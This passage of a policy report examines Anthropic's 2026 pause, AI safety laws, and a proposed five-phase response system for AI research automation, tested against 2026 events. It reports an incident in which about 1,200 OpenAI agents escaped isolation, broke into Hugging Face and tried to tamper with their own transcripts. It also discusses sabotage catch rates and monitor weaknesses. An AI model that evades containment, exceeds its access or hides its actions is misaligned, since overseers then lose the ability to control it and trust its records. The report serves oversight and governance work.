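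Twenty days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its policy did not require a pause at that point, and Amodei described the delay as a proactive decision. A company can therefore show restraint without a binding promise. But because the delay was voluntary, no rule sets out what Anthropic must achieve before ending it. News reports also differ on what was delayed. Nolan describes a delay to training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release.

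The pause may also have cost less than the theory assumes, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked something else in the announcement. They might also react differently to a year-long delay than to a six-week one.

Anthropic made one new promise with a clear trigger. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could get longer over time.

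Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would take six more model generations to reach a dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under Amodei's proposed law. The actual slowdown would be less than 84 days, because the previous model can continue the research during each wait.

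The wait could still be useful if outsiders tested the model during it, since METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation. But as worded, the promise ends after 14 days whatever the tests find. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy framework on the pace of development by that date, which gives it another chance to be specific.

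### What existing laws require

A law can impose the outside penalty that a voluntary promise lacks, and it also applies to rivals. But a requirement to publish plans does not oblige a developer to stop.

| Rule | Duties to publish and report | Duty to stop |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Only what the developer's own framework promises |
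| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No general duty |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No general duty |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 | Give regulators a safety framework and a report on each model; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Go ahead only if the developer judges the risks acceptable by criteria it has set in advance |

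The three state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. This gives developers some reason to keep their promises, because people can more easily notice a broken one and lose trust in the developer. The fines add little to that incentive. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover.

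California comes closest to enforcing if-then commitments, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If the developer promises a pause in its framework, breaking that promise is a violation. But the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law may even discourage firm promises, since a vague framework is easier to obey. Anthropic addresses the law's specific requirements in separate compliance documents, so California can't necessarily enforce a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

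The European code sets a real condition for going ahead, although the developer chooses the criteria and is the first to judge whether they are met. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Some critics think that developers and safety researchers spent years on if-then commitments when they should have pressed governments for direct measures, such as making companies liable for harm or limiting new data centres. Supporters reply that there was little political support for slowing AI by any means, and that the voluntary frameworks prepared the way for the laws that did pass. The state laws do require the kind of document that companies had already learned to write, but the critics are right that they include much less of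 the promise to stop.

### The three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
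- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

A release rule such as Schiff's would not by itself stop a company from using an unreleased model to automate its research. The SAFE AI Act addresses that danger more directly, but most of its measures would start 18 months after the president signed it, which means July 2028 if it were signed in January 2027. AI would probably be able to replace a company's researchers by then, according to the forecast by Lifland and his co-authors.

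A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write tests, but some duties, such as keeping records and admitting outside evaluators, need much less preparation and could start as soon as the bill became law.

Legislating quickly is risky because laws are hard to correct. Karnofsky points out that a company can revise its policy whenever it learns something, while every change to a law means another political battle. He suggests laws that require audited safety practices but let the companies decide the details, or agencies with limited powers that lawmakers can extend later. Either approach would avoid writing a bad test into law, but it would also leave the decision to stop mostly with the companies for longer.

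### The dispute over slowing down together

Companies could try to escape the race by agreeing to slow down together, without waiting for a law. OpenAI now argues for something similar, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It says a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and it wants developers to show at each of several shared thresholds that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

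Competition law makes such agreements risky because it is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, which usually leaves customers paying more for less. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

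Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let the companies discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Companies may use competition law as an excuse for not cooperating, but a broad exemption could let a few large developers divide up the market in the name of safety. Sharing test methods or incident reports restricts nobody's output, so it may need only guidance, not an exemption. An agreement between companies on when to stop training is much closer to what the law forbids. A company that decides on its own to pause is safer legally, but it loses ground to rivals that continue. The cleaner solution is for a government to set the limit, because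 companies then obey a public rule and don't need a private agreement with their rivals.

### Commitments that nobody wrote

A more radical proposal is that developers should honour the if-then commitments they would have written years ago. Someone in 2020 might have proposed that developers pause if an AI system ever deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers have since observed behaviour that at least resembles this. Under the proposal, developers would now pause until safety researchers had agreed on a remedy and developers had put it in place.

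Imagining how someone in 2020 would have seen today's models is useful against a gradual loss of alarm, in which each new model seems only slightly more worrying than the last. It may help people notice how far the standard has moved.

The weakness is that nobody made these promises, so whoever writes them today already knows which thresholds AI has crossed and can choose conditions that do or don't require a pause now. An early threshold may also have been a mistake. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated an AI system's ability to copy itself and survive alone as a reason for stronger safeguards, but a year later the company decided it had set that threshold too low. The pause would also continue indefinitely if safety researchers never agreed on a remedy.

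Commitments that developers put in writing avoid the problem of hindsight. Anthropic keeps every earlier version of its policy on its website. For each new model, it could report which safeguards the 2023 version would have required and why it no longer thinks them necessary. That wouldn't oblige the company to follow the old policy, but readers could see how much of the change came from better knowledge and how much from the old commitments becoming harder to keep.

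## A worked design for AI

Researchers and companies have proposed many parts of a response system for AI, including thresholds, outside evaluators and powers to slow training, but few of their proposals specify who must act, by what date and with whose money. The design below combines these parts with lessons from famine early warning. It is original to this report, and no government or company has adopted or tested it.

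### What others have proposed

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues on a possible intelligence explosion has the longest list of government responses. They want companies to report standard figures on research automation to governments and auditors, because current reporting rules either cover internal use of AI poorly or don't name the indicators to report. Outsiders could evaluate an AI system before its developer uses it internally. Governments could limit how much capabilities grow in a given period, and data centre operators could prepare to pause particular research workloads. The paper doesn't specify which evidence should trigger which measure.

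In a study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, and how society changes as a result. They recommend matching each response to its own kind of evidence, so that security measures follow capability and help for workers follows observed job losses. One of their example triggers is AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. This trigger is advisory because it would prompt planners to revise their assumptions.

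That example also shows how much an indicator's reading depends on its definition. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code was well past 50% by May 2026, but the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision was still 26% in August.

In a March 2025 comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR recommended preparing to require reports and outside oversight above some threshold of scale, and stronger security above some threshold of capability. METR has since published a proposal for telling the public more about the danger of losing control of advanced AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a difficulty that any such scheme faces. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that outsiders could check, and nobody yet has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Outside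 reviewers therefore need to see the evidence itself.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) comes closest to a graded scale of harm. It rates a loss of control by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt).

Automatic triggers for responding to job losses already exist in law. The US extended benefits programme adds up to 13 weeks of unemployment insurance in a state where the insured unemployment rate reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to individuals once the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a version for AI, with extra benefits that would start when measures of displacement passed a preset level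 and phase out as conditions improved.

### The phases for AI research automation

The table grades one developer at a time, using three indicators:

- The *AI-led share* is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision.
- The *pace* is how fast the developer's models are improving, as a multiple of the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, the baseline METR used at Anthropic.
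- The *catch rate* is the share of sabotage attempts that the developer's monitoring detects when testers instruct an AI system to misbehave.

The panel in the table is a standing group of evaluators from several organisations.

| Phase | Indicators | Evidence required | Who classifies | Deadline for a decision | Pre-agreed action | Reserved money or legal power | Stand-down rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
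| 1 Assisted | AI-led share under 5% and pace under 1.25 | The developer's figures | Developer | None | Publish the indicators every quarter | Duty to report | None needed |
| 2 Delegated | Share 5–20%, or pace 1.25–1.5 | Developer can't rule the phase out | Developer, but the panel can overrule it | None; the action is automatic | Log all AI research work, measure the catch rate, and report monthly to the panel | 2% of research computing for oversight | Both indicators below the phase for six months |
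| 3 Accelerating | Share 20–50%, or pace 1.5–2, or AI agents evade the developer's controls | One indicator in range and a different kind of evidence that agrees, or a confirmed incident | Panel | 30 days for the board to publish a plan for Phase 4 | Admit outside evaluators; outsiders test each new model before it does research | 5% of research computing; legal right of access | As Phase 2, and any incident explained and fixed |
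| 4 Doubled | Share 50–90%, or pace 2–4 | Two independent sources, or the developer's own admission | Panel | 14 days for the regulator to confirm or waive the limit | No larger training run and no new model in research, for 90 days at a time | 20% of research computing; power to limit training | Catch rate of 95% in two outside tests a month apart |
| 5 Runaway | Share over 90%, or pace over 4, or AI agents that staff can't stop | As Phase 4, or one confirmed incident | Panel, or the regulator in an emergency | 24 hours | Stop all automated research | Power to make data centres halt named workloads | Cause understood; panel and regulator both approve a restart in steps |

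If nobody decides by the deadline, the action starts anyway. A regulator can waive the Phase 4 limit, but only by publishing its reasons.

Most of these numbers are starting points that should change with better evidence, though a few have some basis. Phase 4 begins at RAND's 50% and at the doubled pace of progress in Anthropic's own threshold. The 20% of computing power in Phase 4 matches the reported overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring. Phase 5 begins at four times the ordinary pace because outside review can't keep up with it. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, during which a company moving at that pace would make about 44 weeks of ordinary progress.

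The Phase 4 limit resembles the "common limits" on pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed and Kaplan has discussed. It differs in that outsiders would judge when a developer could exceed it. It would also apply to every developer in Phase 4, so one that paused would not lose ground to a domestic rival that continued.

### What each column is for

Famine definitions rely on deaths, which come last. The *indicators* column therefore relies mainly on measures that should change before serious harm occurs, though incidents can also raise the phase. The drawback is that a developer can enter Phase 3, and bear the consequences, before anything has gone wrong.

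The *evidence* column addresses cases like North Gaza, which analysts could not classify because they had too little data. In Phase 2 the developer must show that it is below the threshold, while in Phase 4 the panel must show that the developer is above it. The Phase 2 rule means some developers will keep logs and run tests unnecessarily. For Phase 4, at least one source should come from outside programming and mathematics, because Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in those two fields, where a computer can check the answers. That acceleration may not extend to the rest of research.

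Ethiopia ended a dispute about famine by expelling the body responsible for classifying it. An independent panel with a legal right to data, as in the *who classifies* column, would be harder to expel, but it would expose trade secrets to more people, some of whom may later work for a rival. The *deadline* column is meant to prevent delays like the one in 2011, when donors had months of warning about Somalia but no date by which they had to respond. Deadlines also lead to hurried decisions, and a 90-day limit imposed by mistake would be expensive.

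An IPC phase comes with an objective that nobody has to pursue, so the table includes a column of *pre-agreed actions*. Fixed actions can go out of date, as Anthropic found with its lists of required controls, so the panel should review them every six months. Somalia's 2026 plan had steps and officials but too little money, and the column for *reserved money or legal power* is meant to prevent that. One drawback of reserving computing power is that the developer can't use it for its next model, even in ordinary times. The legal powers carry a greater risk. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written mechanism could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

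The *stand-down* column needs the most adaptation. After 2017, donors to Somalia cut their funding while hundreds of thousands of people were still in Phase 4. A rule for ending a response should prevent such early cuts. But unlike a drought, a model's capabilities do not go away, so the Phase 4 limit might never end if it lasted until the pace fell.

FEWS NET maps carry an exclamation mark where an area would probably be at least one phase worse without aid, so readers can see that the area is better off because of aid. An AI developer could similarly remain in Phase 4 with a mark showing that tested safeguards are in place. The mark would lift the limit on training, but the outside evaluators would stay.

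The catch rate is an imperfect basis for lifting a limit. In their paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues note that such tests show whether monitors would notice an AI system that testers have told to misbehave, not whether a system would misbehave unprompted, and they rate the tests' feasibility as low to moderate. Evaluators have run similar exercises, however. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found weaknesses in the monitoring in place up to 21 July.

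The baseline for measuring the pace must also stay fixed. After the 2008 recession, unemployment in many American states stayed high but stopped rising, so the comparison with earlier years would have ended their extended benefits. To prevent this, Congress let states look back three years instead of two. If an AI developer measured its pace against the previous year, a doubled pace would look normal after a year, and the developer would return to Phase 1 without having changed anything.

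### How the rows change for job displacement

For job losses, the main indicator is the rise in unemployment among people from the occupations most exposed to AI. The national rate reacts too slowly because it averages over all workers. If the exposed occupations employ a tenth of the workforce, their unemployment rate must rise by five percentage points to move the national rate by half a point.

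| Phase | Rise above a fixed baseline, three-month average | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.5 points | Publish monthly figures by occupation and district |
| 2 | 0.5–1 point | Register workers for payments and fund job-search help |
| 3 | 1–3 points | 13 more weeks of unemployment benefit; top up wages for people who take lower-paid work |
| 4 | 3–6 points | Cash for people who don't qualify for unemployment benefit |
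| 5 | Over 6 points | Payments to every household in the worst-hit districts; a vote on longer-term support within 60 days |

The other columns become simpler. The national statistics office classifies the phase from its ordinary surveys, and the benefits start without anyone having to approve them because the law makes them an entitlement. The benefits phase out once the rise has stayed below half a point for six months.

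Unemployment is a lagging indicator, but delay matters less for worker aid than for AI safeguards. Money that arrives late still helps someone who has lost a job, while a late safeguard may be useless against an AI system that has already escaped control. This is a good reason to follow RAND's advice and wait for observed effects before helping workers. Officials also don't need to prove that AI caused the job losses, since a worker who lost a job in an ordinary recession needs the money just as much.

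The measure also has basis risk. Companies may stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and a graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation to record, so the index would miss the people affected first. A second indicator, the employment rate of people in their early twenties, would include some of them. There will also be false alarms, as when Sahm's indicator passed its threshold in mid-2024 and no recession followed. Extending benefits unnecessarily costs public money, but most of that money goes to people who are out of work.

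### Running the design over April to December 2026

The test below assumes that the panel, the laws and the reserves already existed in April 2026. None of them did.

| Date | Event | Likely classification | What would have followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic: Phase 2 | Full logs, sabotage tests, monthly figures to the panel |
| June | Anthropic publishes evidence of faster research | Anthropic: Phase 3 | Outside evaluators enter; the board plans for Phase 4 by July |
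| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI: Phase 3 | The same steps at OpenAI |
| August | Anthropic's AI-led share is 26% and its private estimate of pace is just under 2 | Anthropic: still Phase 3, with Phase 4 projected | The panel publishes the estimate and its range |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors it has met its research threshold | Anthropic: Phase 4 | The regulator decides by 24 November, or a 90-day limit starts the next day |

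The April evidence was ambiguous. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic compared how fast its models' scores on a combined capability index grew before and after a chosen model. If the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, growth became 1.86 times as fast. If it changed at Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, growth became 4.28 times as fast, which would be Phase 5. A sensible panel would not have declared an emergency on two months of data, but it could not have ruled out Phase 2.

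Staff surveys would not have settled the matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports a March poll of 130 research staff, whose median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and had also estimated that doubling the overall pace would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that doubling the pace would require only about a fivefold speedup of staff. Anthropic was therefore far from Phase 4 by its own estimate but close to it by Redwood's. In a wider survey by METR (2026), participants put the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge such gains, gave the lowest answers, which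 is another reason for caution.

By June the panel would have had better evidence. Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. It also took 129 moments at which a researcher had made a wrong turn and asked its models what to do next. A Claude model acting as judge rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly, but it tests judgement as well as coding. Together with the 1.86 estimate, this evidence would probably justify Phase 3. A stricter panel might have waited for the AI-led share of 26% in August.

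OpenAI's case rests on an incident described by Chan and colleagues. Roughly 1,200 of the company's agents, which were supposed to work on hacking tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This is clear evidence that agents had evaded OpenAI's controls, but little evidence of how much of its research AI was doing. Under the design, OpenAI's board would have had 30 days to publish a plan. Congress had no deadline, and a Senate subcommittee heard from METR's president on 30 September (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

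The autumn evidence on Anthropic was close to the threshold for leaving Phase 3. METR's estimate of 1.9 for the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores had a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. A panel could reasonably have stayed in Phase 3 until the company's admission on 10 November removed the doubt.

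The limit would then have started by 25 November at the latest. Anthropic announced its own delay of at least six weeks on 30 November, so the design would have gained only five days. It would have had larger effects before and after that. Anthropic would have had outside evaluators from about June instead of 12 August, when METR's team arrived. OpenAI might have found the weaknesses in its monitoring in the spring, if it had been in Phase 2 by then. Outsiders would have decided when Anthropic's delay could end.

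These results benefit from hindsight. Anyone choosing thresholds in December knows that Anthropic's readings were 26% and about 1.9, and can set the thresholds so that the warnings look timely. Some thresholds affect the results more than others. If Phase 4 began at a pace of 1.75, the panel would probably have called it in August, and if it began at 2.5, Anthropic would still be in Phase 3. The evidence was also private at the time, and nobody knows what harm, if any, the earlier steps would have prevented. A single run can't show how often the rules would give false alarms, though it can show whether they are workable.

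The run also exposes a weakness in the design, because Phase 3 may be too short for slow preparations. If Anthropic's AI-led share followed an ordinary S-shaped curve from 1% in mid-March to 26% in mid-August, it would have passed 5% in late May, 20% at the end of July and 50% at the end of September. Two readings are a poor basis for a curve, but if this one is roughly right, a developer could go from the start of Phase 3 to the start of Phase 4 in two months. Serious security takes longer than that to build, so work on it and other slow preparations has to begin in Phase 2 or earlier.

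### Attacks on the design

**A developer that withholds data.** Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR depends on such companies for access and acknowledges that criticising their redactions could affect what they show it in future. In this design, the panel has a legal right to the data and treats a missing indicator as if it had reached the next phase, so a developer gains nothing by openly refusing to provide it.

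A quieter and more effective method would be to have staff click "approve" on work they haven't read. This could keep the AI-led share low because the share depends on what counts as high-level supervision. The panel can sample the logs and interview staff, but it will miss some of these cases, and it will miss more as AI systems produce more of the records it checks.

AI capability can jump fast enough to skip a phase, and the pace indicator is poorly suited to such jumps. Mythos Preview, for example, gained about eight points on the capability index in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. If the panel acts on two months of data, it will sometimes declare Phase 5 by mistake. But if it waits for six months of data while the true pace is four times the ordinary rate, two years' worth of ordinary progress will happen before it acts.

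Starting in Phase 3, each new model is tested before it does research. This gives some protection because the test doesn't depend on a trend. It would not catch a jump that came from better tools around an old model, or one at a developer still in Phase 2. The indicators don't stop this attack, so the only protection is in cases where a test applies.

The panel that classifies the phases could come under political pressure, as FEWS NET did when it withdrew an alert after its funder objected. A levy fixed in law would fund the panel, and the panel would have to publish its votes and reasons, so a minister could not easily have a finding removed in private. A government could also press the panel to raise a phase in order to slow a company it disliked. Published thresholds would make this harder but not impossible, because the panel would still use some judgement.

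These safeguards would mostly prevent private meddling, but they would not protect the panel from a government that changes the law. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, and a government with that view could repeal the levy or never pass it. It could also abolish the panel openly, which would succeed, as open abolition did in Ethiopia.

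**A rival country outside the system.** The first three phases would mostly still work, because logs, tests and outside evaluators slow a developer only a little. Phase 4 would not, because its limit lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the most advanced closed models by four months. One 90-day limit would use up about three-quarters of a lead that size, and a renewal would use up the rest. Few governments would confirm the limit if it meant losing that lead.

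Without an agreement with the rival, this attack succeeds against Phases 4 and 5. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses one such agreement, Plan A, proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly and let each other see almost all AI research, including training code and experiments, so that each could object to anything it found dangerous. This would make the indicators in the table much easier to check, but it would require both countries to give up nearly all their AI research secrets. A country that is catching up also has less reason to accept a limit than one that is ahead.
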